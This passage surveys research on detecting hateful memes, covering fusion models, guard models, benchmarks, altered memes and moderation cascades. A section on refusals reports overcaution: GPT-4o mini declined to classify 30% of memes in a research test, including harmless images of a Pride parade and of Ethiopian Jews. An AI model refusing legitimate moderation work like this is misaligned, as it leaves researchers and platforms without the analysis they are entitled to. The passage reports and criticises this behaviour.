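Velioglu and Rose came third in the Hateful Memes Challenge with an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 76.5%. They trained many versions of one model, VisualBERT, and classified each meme by majority vote of the best 27, which added about 2.5% to both scores. They also added 428 memes to the training data. Most came from another public dataset, and they relabeled these by hand because they judged most of that dataset's labels to be wrong. Running 27 models on every upload would be expensive for a large platform, and later systems have scored higher with a single model.

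### How models combine a picture with words

Most systems start with one encoder for the picture and another for the words, and each produces a list of numbers. Combining these lists is called fusion, and systems differ in when they do it.

Late fusion gives the picture and the words separate scores and averages them. In the 2020 tests it had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.690 for the text model alone. Averaging can't represent a meaning that depends on the combination, as a second example from Kiela and colleagues shows. The words "look how many people love you" are an insult over a picture of a tumbleweed. If this meme and the skunk meme trade pictures, neither makes sense as an insult. Let f be the picture's score and g the words' score, and suppose the system flags a meme when f + g is above a threshold t. To get all four memes right, it needs:

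- f(skunk) + g(smell) > t
- f(tumbleweed) + g(people) > t
- f(skunk) + g(people) ≤ t
- f(tumbleweed) + g(smell) ≤ t

The first two lines add up to more than 2t, and the last two add up to at most 2t. But both totals contain the same four numbers, so no choice of scores works.

Early fusion combines the inputs before the main model processes them. Velioglu and Rose's VisualBERT does it in four steps:

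1. An object detector picks out 100 regions of the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers.
2. A learned layer converts each description to 768 numbers, the format the model uses for words.
3. The model processes the words and regions as a single sequence. Each layer updates the numbers for every item using a weighted mix of all the others, so the numbers for "smell" can come to depend on the skunk.
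4. A classifier turns the result into a score.

Early fusion models had the best AUROCs in the first tests, up to 0.754. Their developers had usually pretrained them on photographs with captions that describe the picture. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) argues that this is poor preparation for memes, whose words often have a quite different meaning from the picture.

Their system, Hate-CLIPper, uses intermediate fusion, which combines the two encoders' outputs before any classification. The usual way is to join the two lists end to end and let a classifier work out how they relate. Hate-CLIPper instead multiplies every number in the picture's list a by every number in the words' list b, which gives a feature-interaction matrix:

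R = a ⊗ b, where the entry in row j and column k is a_j × b_k

In a toy example, a has one number for "smells bad" and one for "deserted", and b has one for "praises a smell" and one for "claims popularity". The skunk is then (1, 0) and the tumbleweed is (0, 1). The sentence praising a smell is also (1, 0), and the one claiming popularity is also (0, 1).

| Picture | Words | Row 1 of R | Row 2 of R | Sum of the diagonal |
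|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk | Love the way you smell today | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Skunk | Look how many people love you | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Tumbleweed | Love the way you smell today | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Tumbleweed | Look how many people love you | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum of the entries now separates the two insults from the other two memes, which no average of separate scores could do.

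In the real system each list has 1,024 numbers, so the matrix has over a million entries and the classifier needs about 1.1 billion trainable weights. Kumar and Nandakumar also tried keeping only the diagonal, which has 1,024 entries. This version needed 5 million trainable weights and had the best AUROC on the 1,000-meme test set, 0.858, against 0.851 for the full matrix and 0.838 for joining the two lists end to end.

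Most of the improvement over 2020 came from the encoders. Hate-CLIPper uses CLIP, whose picture and word embeddings share a space, and leaves it unchanged during training. In 2020, joining the two embeddings end to end scored 0.678 with separately trained encoders. The same method scored 0.16 higher with CLIP, and multiplying the embeddings instead of joining them added another 0.02. On Tamil memes, multiplying did no better than joining, probably because CLIP had never been trained on Tamil words in Latin letters.

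Hate-CLIPper's score of 0.858 is above the 0.827 recorded for people, but this doesn't show that it is better at the task, because the model's score measures how well it ranks memes across all thresholds, while a person who answers only yes or no has one threshold. In a later test on more memes, Hate-CLIPper's accuracy was 76.5%, well below the annotators' 84.7%.

Other CLIP-based systems add information before fusion. According to *MemeCLIP* (2024), MOMENTA, one of the first, also analyzes regions of the picture and the names that appear in the words, while others convert the picture into a caption and give everything to a language model. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) trains a small network to decide how much weight each meme's picture should get relative to its words. The network gave the picture an average weight of 0.68 when the hate was mainly visual and 0.35 when it was mainly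 in the words. But GatedCLIP's AUROC on the validation memes was only 0.66, compared with 0.826 for Hate-CLIPper's best version. Part of the reason may be that GatedCLIP's weighted average of the two lists, unlike Hate-CLIPper's matrix, contains no products of picture and word features. GatedCLIP also used a smaller version of CLIP.

Adding the picture may help less on ordinary posts than on a dataset designed to require it. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) used 5,000 tweets with images to compare models. A model that used both text and picture had an F1 of 0.771, against at most 0.754 for models that used only one. The test set was only a tenth of the tweets, so this difference could be due to chance. A text-only model was better at finding implicit hate, such as coded phrases, but the combined model had a higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms. The annotators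 said they had relied on both text and picture for 61% of the tweets that weren't neutral, and on the picture alone for 1%.

### Contrastive training and looking up similar memes

A hateful meme and its benign confounder share a picture or a sentence, so their embeddings tend to be close. Contrastive training moves them apart. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, apply it to vision-language models in two stages. In the first, they train the model on labeled memes to answer "hateful" or "benign", together with a small added network that produces an embedding and a score for each meme. In the second, they freeze the large model and continue training only the small network. For each training meme with embedding g, the system searches the training set for a very similar meme with the same label (g⁺) and a very similar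 one with the opposite label (g⁻). The training then minimizes

L = −log [ e^(sim(g, g⁺)) / (e^(sim(g, g⁺)) + e^(sim(g, g⁻))) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity. If the meme starts out closer to the one with the wrong label, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.80. If training changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.37. For a hateful meme, the nearest harmless one may well be its own confounder, so the training concentrates on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

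Once similar memes with the same label lie close together, the system can classify a new meme by looking up its neighbors. Each hateful neighbor adds its similarity to a total, and each harmless one subtracts it:

score = σ(±sim₁ ± sim₂ ± … ± sim_K)

With two hateful neighbors at similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a harmless one at 0.8, the total is 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69. Accuracy improved as Mei and colleagues looked up more neighbors, up to about 20.

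The base model was Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On Hateful Memes it had an AUROC of 0.719 and an accuracy of 63.2% with no training, 0.863 and 78.6% after ordinary training, and 0.911 and 82.1% after both stages. Putting four labeled examples in the untrained model's prompt made almost no difference. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from the first stage, since skipping the second lowered the AUROC only to 0.902. Looking up neighbors did no better than the ordinary classifier when the test and training memes came from the same dataset, but it helped much more on memes from other datasets.

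### Results up to 2026

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* starts from the theory that a hateful meme takes for granted that one group is good and another bad, and supports this with a false claim. In the paper's example, the words over a picture of a friendly handshake between a white police officer and a Black child describe the handshake as catching criminals young.

SHIELD has three parts. The first multiplies the picture and word embeddings entry by entry, much like Hate-CLIPper's diagonal. The second asks a fine-tuned language model whether the meme makes false claims and uses the model's internal numbers instead of its answer. The third links each word to the picture regions that the language model associates with it. SHIELD had an AUROC of 0.875 on Hateful Memes, but the language model alone had 0.867, so the other two parts added little. They helped much more on Harm-P, a cleaned-up set of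 memes about American politics, where they raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.726.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, look at background knowledge. A meme that alludes to a historical event makes no sense to a model that doesn't know about the event. Their method, ProKDA, trains a vision-language model in three stages:

1. For each training meme, two AI agents search Wikipedia and write an explanation of the words, the picture and their combined meaning. The model learns to produce these explanations.
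2. The model learns to answer only whether a meme is hateful.
3. The model trains again on the memes about which it was least confident, this time learning to prefer the right answer over the wrong one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, ProKDA reached 83.5% accuracy on the 1,000-meme test set. Accuracy was 75.6% with the second stage alone, 81.9% with the first two stages, and 80.4% with the last two. Training the model to explain and classify in one response gave 72.0%. Most of the remaining errors were on memes with very indirect insults. In one, a picture of people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen had a caption about vegetable soup, and the model missed that "vegetable" referred to the people.

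*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, March 2026) presents M³, a benchmark that tests models on memes as people posted them. The models get no special training for the test. Software collected 3.8 million images with their posts from X, 4chan and the Chinese network Weibo. Filtering, labeling by three AI models and human checks reduced these to 2,455 memes, of which 1,318 are hateful.

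The table lists results from these studies. M³ is a different dataset from Hateful Memes, so its rows can't be compared with the others.

| Method | Test memes | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2020) | Hateful Memes, 1,000 | 0.827 | 84.7% |
| VisualBERT (2020) | Hateful Memes, 1,000 | 0.754 | 69.5% |
| Competition winner (2020) | Hateful Memes, 2,000 new | 0.845 | not given |
| Hate-CLIPper (2022) | Hateful Memes, 1,000 | 0.858 | not given |
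| Hate-CLIPper, repeated by SHIELD's researchers | Hateful Memes, 3,140 | 0.808 | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL with contrastive training (2025) | Hateful Memes | 0.911 | 82.1% |
| SHIELD (2025) | Hateful Memes, 3,140 | 0.875 | 80.1% |
| ProKDA (2026) | Hateful Memes, 1,000 | not given | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no special training | M³, 2,455 | not given | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | M³, 2,455 | not given | 86.3% |
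| Gemini 3, no special training | M³, 2,455 | not given | 67.0% |

Even the Hateful Memes rows can't be read as a ranking. SHIELD's test set combines all the released test memes with the unused validation memes, and only 44% of it is hateful. Hate-CLIPper's AUROC was 0.05 lower on that set than in its own paper, a drop about as large as the gap between SHIELD and some of the other systems. Differences of a point or two in accuracy could also be due to chance on 1,000 memes, where the margin of error around ProKDA's 83.5% is about 2.3 points either way.

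Some published scores are too high because of mistakes in testing. The dataset has two validation sets, of 500 and 540 memes, and 400 memes are in both. Kumar and Nandakumar found that an earlier study had trained on one and tested on the other, so they disregarded its results. According to *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, two other systems scored lower in its tests than in their own papers because the original researchers had chosen the final version of each model by its score on the test set.

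Harm-P may be the worst case, as its training and test sets originally shared many memes. Mei and colleagues report 87.6% accuracy on Harm-P for Hate-CLIPper and 91.6% for their own method. In the SHIELD paper's tests, which removed the duplicates, Hate-CLIPper scored 63.9% and SHIELD scored 67.6%.

General-purpose commercial models may already match or exceed these specialized systems. Xu, Wang and colleagues left such models out because the models' safety filters may block discussion of very hateful memes. But the *SingGuard* paper reports an F1 of 0.878 for GPT-5.1 on Hateful Memes. If no more than half of the test memes were hateful, that implies an accuracy of at least 86%, slightly above the annotators' in 2020. The dataset has been public for six years, so some of its memes may have been in the model's training data.

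### Whether M³ shows that AI is not ready

Xing and colleagues conclude that current AI can't fully replace human moderators, partly because the models did much worse at naming the kind of hate than at detecting it. Choosing among eight categories, no model picked exactly the right ones for more than 42% of the memes.

Another reason is that the models made poor use of the post that accompanied each meme. Adding the post's text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 90.3% to 86.5% and GPT-4o's from 86.3% to 85.5%, although it raised Gemini 3's from 67.0% to 73.4%. Xing and colleagues included the posts because a harmless meme can become hateful beside a particular post. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 90% of the memes correctly without the posts, so the labels can't often depend on them.

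The high scores also partly measure agreement with the models that labeled the images, as with SafeVision's main dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored highest on the basic question of whether a meme is hateful, was one of the three models that produced the labels. The software accepted a label automatically when the three models largely agreed, and people then voted only on whether to keep each meme.

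Gemini 3's low accuracy may be partly due to how the memes were labeled. It flagged only 42% of the hateful memes, but 93% of the memes it flagged were hateful. In M³, hostility between political parties and fear-mongering about epidemics count as hate, and about a quarter of the hateful memes are in the politics category. A model that used the usual definition of hate, an attack based on a protected trait, would label many of these harmless. Language may be another cause, since Gemini 3 flagged only 17% of the hateful memes from Weibo, which are mostly in Chinese, even when it was given the post text.

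### From one meme dataset to another

A classifier can score well on a dataset by learning a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in that dataset but not elsewhere. For example, it may learn to detect the red banners around many swastikas. Testing on a second dataset can reveal this.

Mei and colleagues ran this test between Hateful Memes and HarMeme, a set of real memes about COVID-19. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-VL. In the last column, the system was trained on the other dataset but classified each test meme using similar labeled memes retrieved from the test dataset's training set.

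| Tested on | No training | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the other dataset, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.719 | 0.911 | 0.595 | 0.771 |
| HarMeme | 0.648 | 0.932 | 0.579 | 0.888 |

Training on the wrong dataset gave worse results than no training. Shortcuts probably explain part of this, and so do the labels. HarMeme's labels mark harmful memes, which need not be hateful. The SHIELD paper gives the example of a meme that refers to drinking disinfectant and attacks nobody. A classifier that identified hate perfectly would still do badly on these labels.

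Classifying memes in the HarMeme dataset may depend less on combining pictures and words than it does in Hateful Memes. In SHIELD's tests, a CLIP model given only the image had an AUROC of 0.924 on HarMeme, close to SHIELD's 0.938. On Hateful Memes the gap was larger, 0.796 against 0.875. The image-only model may still have used some of the text, because CLIP can read some of the words in a picture.

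Looking up neighbors recovered most of the loss on HarMeme, which suggests that the embeddings still contained useful information and that the final classifier had specialized. A platform could therefore adapt to a new kind of meme by adding labeled examples to a database, without retraining. Someone still has to find and label those examples, and HarMeme's training set has about 3,000. The method recovered less in the other direction, where its AUROC of 0.771 was only slightly above the untrained model's.

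Training on several datasets at once doesn't necessarily help either. SHIELD's AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.919 on COVID-19 memes and from 0.726 to 0.676 on political memes when it was trained on both sets together.

### Reading errors and altered memes

Most tests on Hateful Memes give the model the words as typed text. A platform has to extract them with OCR, which can misread them. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by running OCR on every meme. They then made nine altered versions of each test set by degrading the words or the picture or by adding material, while keeping the message readable to people. The test sets came from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, a set of memes about women, and the three systems they tested predate the current generation.

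Aggarwal and colleagues write in their summary that the alterations cut macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, by up to 10%, but their detailed results include losses of up to 28% on HarMeme. Averaged over the nine alterations, the loss was 7–10% on HarMeme, 3–6% on MAMI and 1–2% on Hateful Memes. The systems had a macro-F1 of only 0.61 to 0.64 on the original memes in Hateful Memes, so they had less to lose there, and the small loss isn't a sign of robustness.

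Alterations that affected only the words lowered performance by less than 2% on Hateful Memes and MAMI but by up to 10% on HarMeme, so the dependence on OCR varied by dataset. Systems built on CLIP or a vision-language model may depend on OCR less because they can read some of the words from the image itself.

To make the model more robust to altered memes, the researchers tried contrastive training, which taught it to give a meme and its altered copies similar embeddings, and a form of adversarial training that disturbs the embeddings instead of the pixels. They also averaged the two models. None of the training used the alterations in the test.

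Aggarwal and colleagues report that the averaged model worked well against many of the alterations on two of the three datasets, though the average gains were modest. For the system they tried to repair, it removed the performance loss on Hateful Memes, which had been only 0.8%. On HarMeme it reduced the loss from 9.9% to 9.1%, and it recovered at most about five points for any single alteration. On MAMI the loss grew from 3.0% to 5.3%. The researchers think this happened because MAMI's images were already of poor quality, so more varied training had little to add.

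## Vision-language models as moderators

A trained meme detector applies only the definition of hate its annotators used. When a company changes its rules, as Meta did in January 2025, it has to relabel images and train the detector again. A vision-language model can take the rules as text along with each image, so the company can change the rules by editing the text.

### From policy text to a label

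Moderation with such a model takes four steps:

1. The operator writes a prompt that contains the policy, with a definition of each category, and says what form the answer should take.
2. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of embeddings, which the model processes together with the words of the prompt.
3. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next.
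4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a program extracts the label.

The operator can also compute a score from the logits of the two possible labels, at the point where the model is about to write one of them:

p(unsafe) = e^(ℓ_unsafe) / (e^(ℓ_unsafe) + e^(ℓ_safe))

If the logits are 2.5 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the score for "unsafe" is 0.88. Accepting the word the model writes is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. A platform that uses the score instead can flag images at 0.3 to miss fewer hateful ones, or remove posts automatically only above 0.95.

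Companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal its logits. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini to state its confidence as a percentage and used that as the score. Such a percentage may not match how often the model is right.

Many of these models also give a reason. LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) writes a rating, a category and then a short explanation. SafeVision also puts its explanation after the label. The models generate text in order, so an explanation that follows the label can't affect it. The explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant part of the picture, but it isn't a record of how the model reached the label. In a check of LlavaGuard's output by Helff and colleagues, people agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the explanations.

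### Editing the policy without retraining

LlavaGuard's policy lists, for each category, what an image may and may not show. An operator can move an item from one list to the other, or declare a whole category allowed. The untuned model that LlavaGuard started from usually identified what was in a picture, but changing the policy had little effect on its answers.

Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard on edited policies. They took images labeled unsafe, added a statement to the policy that the violated category was allowed, and changed the label to safe. In other examples they allowed up to three unrelated categories and kept the original label, so the model wouldn't learn that any exception makes an image safe.

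Each model's score is the harmonic mean of two measures. One is the share of policy exceptions it got right, and the other is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images. The larger LlavaGuard scored 89.9 and GPT-4o scored 77.3. These scores look better than they are, because a model that calls every image safe would score 66.7, with all the exceptions right and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which called nearly every image safe in this test, scored 66.9.

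Safety training can also make a model worse at applying new rules. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how Alibaba's moderation models of that name, released in June 2026, scored on image tasks with revised review standards. The untuned 32-billion-parameter base model scored 58.6 out of 100 with Chinese instructions and 57.6 with English ones. After safety training, the version that answers directly scored 48.3 and 54.9, while the version that reasons first scored 62.5 and 65.2. No model in the comparison scored above 67.3. Safety training may have fixed the old rules more firmly in the version that answers directly.

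Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision on eight categories missing from its training data, including bullying and cults, by giving it written definitions and four examples described in words. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard, while the 2-billion-parameter version tended to use the categories it had learned instead. None of the eight was a new kind of hate. A written description of a newly adopted hate symbol helps only if the model can match the words to the shape.

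A company that edits its policy still has to retest the model. The new text can shift the scores on every image, including those the edit wasn't about, so the old thresholds may no longer be appropriate.

### Guard models and their hate categories

Guard models differ in what they were built to judge. The table lists six families.

| Model | Parameters and base model | Training data | Hate category for images? |
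|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.5 or 7 billion, Llava-OneVision | 4,571 examples, some with edited policies | Yes, combined with humiliation and harassment |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion, Llama 3.2 | 22,500 requests with images, and 40,034 with replies | Only as part of a conversation |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion, Llama 4 Scout | Text and multiple images, used jointly | Only as part of a conversation |
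| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion, Gemma 3 | Includes generated adversarial images | No |
| SafeVision | 2 or 8 billion, InternVL2.5 | 524,875 images, 3,255 of them in the hate category | Yes, combined with bullying |
| Yuvion VL | 8 or 32 billion, Qwen3-VL | Alibaba's moderation data, with public and generated data | Yes |

ShieldGemma 2, which Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) describe in *ShieldGemma 2*, covers sexually explicit, violent and dangerous images but not hate.

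The Llama Guard models have a hate category, but they classify conversations with a chatbot. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) defines hate as responses that demean or dehumanize people because of traits such as race or religion. The model checks either the user's request, including its image, or the chatbot's written reply. If a user uploads a racist caricature and asks when it was first published, the request is harmless, so "safe" could be a correct answer. Chi and colleagues state that the model isn't meant to classify images on their own. NVIDIA's documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the same purpose for Llama Guard 4, which can also process several images at once.

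Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.894 for hate in Meta's own test of chatbot replies. When Helff and colleagues used it on images alone, however, it flagged only 0.56% of the unsafe ones.

Xu and colleagues report results for hate on their own test images. The false positive rate in this table is the share of non-hateful images, including those with other kinds of harm, that the model labeled as hate.

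| Model | Recall on hate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.2% | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.8% | 0.686 |
| LlavaGuard, an older 34-billion version | 0.41 | 2.0% | 0.484 |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion, no safety training | 0.17 | 0.1% | 0.280 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.03 | 2.8% | 0.043 |

SafeVision and GPT-4o have nearly the same F1 score on a test with only 72 hateful images, but they make different errors. SafeVision found 41 of the hateful images and raised about 5 false alarms, while GPT-4o found 47 and raised about 18. A platform that sends flagged images to reviewers might prefer GPT-4o's balance. The recall figures for the other three models aren't possible with 72 hateful images, so those models seem to have been tested on a different number. The labels also came partly from a model related to SafeVision, which gives SafeVision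 an advantage.

Only 0.6% of SafeVision's training images are hateful, while 62% are sexual. Its recall is 0.57 on hateful images, 0.73 on sexual ones and 0.89 on violent ones. A lack of data can't fully explain the low recall on hate, because the training set had about as many violent images as hateful ones. Hate may be harder to recognize from a picture.

On Hateful Memes, the larger Yuvion VL scored 79.8, compared with 71.5 for its untuned base model. Among large commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 74.0. Specialized meme detectors a quarter of Yuvion VL's size have reached 82–84% accuracy, though not necessarily on the same memes. Yuvion VL had a clearer lead on MMHS, a set of tweets with pictures, scoring 67.6 to Opus 4.6's 60.3. But Alibaba's team had set aside 10,000 other MMHS examples for training, so Yuvion VL had an advantage there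 too.

### Instructions, definitions and step-by-step reasoning

The wording of the prompt affects the results, as it did for GPT-4V on UnsafeBench. On Hateful Memes, *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 87.8 for GPT-5.1, while *Yuvion VL* reports only 74.0 for the newer GPT-5.4. OpenAI's model is unlikely to have become that much worse at the task. The tests may have used different memes, measures and prompts, so each score depends on the test as well as the model.

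The Yuvion VL prompt defines a hateful meme as content that uses the combination of image and text to attack people because of their identity. Read literally, this excludes memes whose words are hateful on their own, which make up about a tenth of the original test set, so a model that followed the definition exactly would lose points. The prompt also requires a one-word answer, so a model can't work out an indirect meaning in writing.

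Letting the model reason before answering had mixed results. The table compares scores from *Yuvion VL* for versions that answer directly and versions that write out their reasoning.

| Model | Hateful Memes, direct | Hateful Memes, reasoning | MMHS, direct | MMHS, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 68.8 | 73.3 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 71.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
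| Yuvion VL, 8 billion | 76.2 | 72.9 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Yuvion VL, 32 billion | 79.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 66.1 |

Reasoning helped the untuned models on memes, where the task is to connect a picture with a sentence. It didn't help them on the tweets, and it hurt the tuned models on both. One explanation is that tuning had already taught the direct versions to make the connection, so writing out a long argument mainly gave the model more chances to make mistakes. But the direct and reasoning versions were trained differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

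Reasoning can also lead a model to find hate that isn't there. Selvanayagam and Kurti prompted GPT-4o mini to describe the picture, interpret the words and then analyze any stereotypes in the combination of the two. The model flagged a harmless meme that joked about a bank taking someone's house, because the picture showed a Native American and it connected the joke to the displacement of Native peoples. Instructing a model to look for stereotypes may encourage this kind of error.

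### How developers train these models

Most guard models start as general vision-language models. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, each with an image, a policy and the right answer. The training raises the probability of each token in the right answer. Because an explanation has many more tokens than a label, most of the training can go into the explanation. Xu and colleagues correct for this with a weighted loss:

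loss = Σ (m_t × L_t) / Σ m_t, where L_t = −log p_t

Here p_t is the probability the model gives the correct token at position t, and m_t is the weight of that token. Suppose the label is one token with a loss of 1.2, and the explanation is 30 tokens with a loss of 0.2 each. With equal weights, the label contributes 1.2 of the total 7.2, or 17%. If the label's weight is 10, it contributes 12 of 18, or 67%. As the researchers raised the weight, accuracy improved and then fell.

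Training on varied questions about each image also improved accuracy. In a trial with 2,000 training images, a model trained only to produce a label and explanation from the policy reached 63% accuracy, while one trained on seven kinds of question reached 80%. For one kind, the researchers deleted the correct category from the policy and trained the model to decline to answer, so that it would rely on the policy it was given. Llama Guard 3 Vision's developers similarly dropped random categories that an example didn't violate and shuffled the numbering, so the model couldn't memorize the list.

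SafeVision's training then repeated a cycle of testing the model, revising the policy and cleaning the data. GPT-4o examined the model's mistakes and added missing cases to the policy. Four models, including SafeVision, voted on which training images to keep, and SafeVision's vote counted for more in each round. This removes mislabeled images but can also remove correctly labeled ones that are hard for the model to classify. Finally, the developers used direct preference optimization. They paired each wrong answer from a validation set with a correct one and trained the model to prefer the correct one.

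Alibaba's team focused on images that look alike but need different labels, such as a cultural symbol and a banned emblem. The training software finds the categories the model currently confuses, retrieves similar-looking images from them, and keeps an image only if the model gives the right and wrong labels nearly equal probability. It then puts several of these images into one prompt, so the model has to compare them directly. Replacing the selected images with random ones lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points on two general vision tests. The method suits telling a temple swastika from a Nazi one, but the paper doesn't report testing it on that task.

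The team also trained the reasoning version with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depends mainly on whether the final decision is correct, and also on whether the reasoning agrees with it. The team had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions where its results varied. Training on this 6% of the data, from easier to harder questions, gave an accuracy of 63.5%, against 63.2% for all the data. Reinforcement learning raised the average safety score from 84.2 to 85.6, a small gain compared with that from the earlier training.

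LlavaGuard and Yuvion VL both learned to explain their decisions from text that other models had written to fit a known answer. Alibaba's team discarded reasoning that led to a different conclusion, or sent it for checking. The models therefore learned to argue convincingly for a label, and can be expected to write fluent explanations even when the label is wrong.

### Refusals

General-purpose assistants sometimes decline to process an offensive image. In September 2025, Selvanayagam and Kurti tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 500 labeled memes from the Hateful Memes training set. They got usable results for 487 memes, and for 144 of these (30%) the model replied only that it couldn't help.

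The researchers sent GPT-4o mini each of the 144 pictures again without its words. The model refused 72 and described the other 72. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o mini has separate safety filters for pictures and words, and that these had blocked the memes before the model could process the two together.

The evidence that pictures trigger refusals is stronger than the evidence that words do. If the model refuses a picture sent alone, the picture is clearly enough to cause a refusal. But the researchers never sent the words alone, so the other 72 refusals may have come from the combination of picture and words, or from a prompt that asked about hateful memes. They also retried each picture only once, and the model can refuse an input on one attempt and answer it on the next. Testing from outside can't show whether a separate filter caused a refusal or the model learned to refuse during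 training.

Some refusals were plainly mistakes. A photograph of Adolf Hitler caused a refusal, but so did a popular meme of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio laughing and pictures of a Pride parade and of Ethiopian Jews. A service that treated every refusal as a sign of hate would remove pictures of the groups it was trying to protect.

Selvanayagam and Kurti counted refusals as "hateful" in their scores. Counted this way, the system caught 113 of 125 hateful memes and flagged 104 of 362 harmless ones. The paper describes these counts as excluding refusals, but they add up to all 487 memes. Of the 217 flagged memes, 144 were refusals. Only 113 of the flagged memes were hateful, so at least 31 of the 104 false positives were refusals, and possibly all of them were. Counting refusals as hateful also raises recall. The model itself labeled only 73 memes hateful, so recall would be at most 58% instead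 of 90% if refusals counted as misses.

Other comparisons have the same problem. Chi and colleagues counted refusals by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as "unsafe" when they compared them with Llama Guard 3 Vision, as Qu and colleagues had done with GPT-4V. On users' requests, the false positive rate was 48.5% for GPT-4o and 68.1% for GPT-4o mini, compared with 5.2% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Chi and colleagues don't give the number of refusals, so readers can't tell how much of the gap refusals caused. The Yuvion VL team left Opus 4.6, the model that had beaten Yuvion VL on Hateful Memes, out of its in-house tests because of "guardrail issues".

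Newer assistants may refuse less often. GPT-5.5 labeled all 30 hateful images in Chu and colleagues' test. An operator can limit the harm from refusals by recording each one as a separate outcome and sending the image to a person or a guard model.

### Cost, speed and cascades

Small guard models are now fast enough to process large numbers of uploads. The table shows how long 1,000 images would take, processed one after another, based on published times per image. The SafeVision times are from an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and the small LlavaGuard time is from the older A100.

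| Model | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| SafeVision, 8 billion, label only | 65 seconds |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion | 75 seconds |
| SafeVision, 8 billion, with explanation | 5 minutes |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 7 minutes |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion | 36 minutes |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion | 81 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 84 minutes |

Generating text takes up much of the time a vision-language model needs to moderate an image. Without any acceleration, SafeVision needed 1.75 seconds per image, and limiting the length of its answers cut this to 0.70 seconds. Sending many requests at once to a large commercial model shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

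The hosting company DeepInfra lists Llama Guard 4 12B at $0.18 per million tokens on its product page. If the policy, image and answer total 2,000 tokens, moderating 1,000 images costs 36 cents. A larger model priced at $2 per million tokens would cost $4 for the same work, and more if it wrote out its reasoning.

A cascade reduces computation further by running a small classifier on every image and sending only the doubtful ones to a larger model. Xu and colleagues used one to build SafeVision's training set. A small classifier screened 400 million web images, and four vision-language models checked only the images it flagged.

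Suppose 1,000 of a million images uploaded to a platform are hateful. A fast classifier takes 0.065 seconds per image and sends a larger model 90% of the hateful images and 5% of the harmless ones, 50,850 in all. The larger model takes 5 seconds per image and flags 90% of the hateful images it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Larger model on everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Processing time | 1,389 hours | 89 hours |
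| Hateful images flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless images flagged | 19,980 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Precision | 4% | 45% |

The precision is probably an overestimate, because harmless images that confuse the small classifier, such as a museum's photograph of a Nazi flag, are likely to confuse the larger one too. The larger classifier's false positive rate on these images would probably be above 2%.

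How much recall is lost depends on which hateful images the small classifier misses, since the larger model never receives them. A classifier that analyzes only the picture would give the photograph of a refugee family in the pest-control meme a low score and let it through, although a larger model might well detect the insult. The small classifier is most likely to miss images like this, which need the larger model most. Selvanayagam and Kurti propose a cascade in which simple checks clear only the obviously safe images, but they didn't test it. A platform could also send every image that contains words to the larger model, which would protect against this error but raise the cost on services where memes are common.

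## Hateful messages hidden inside AI-generated scenes

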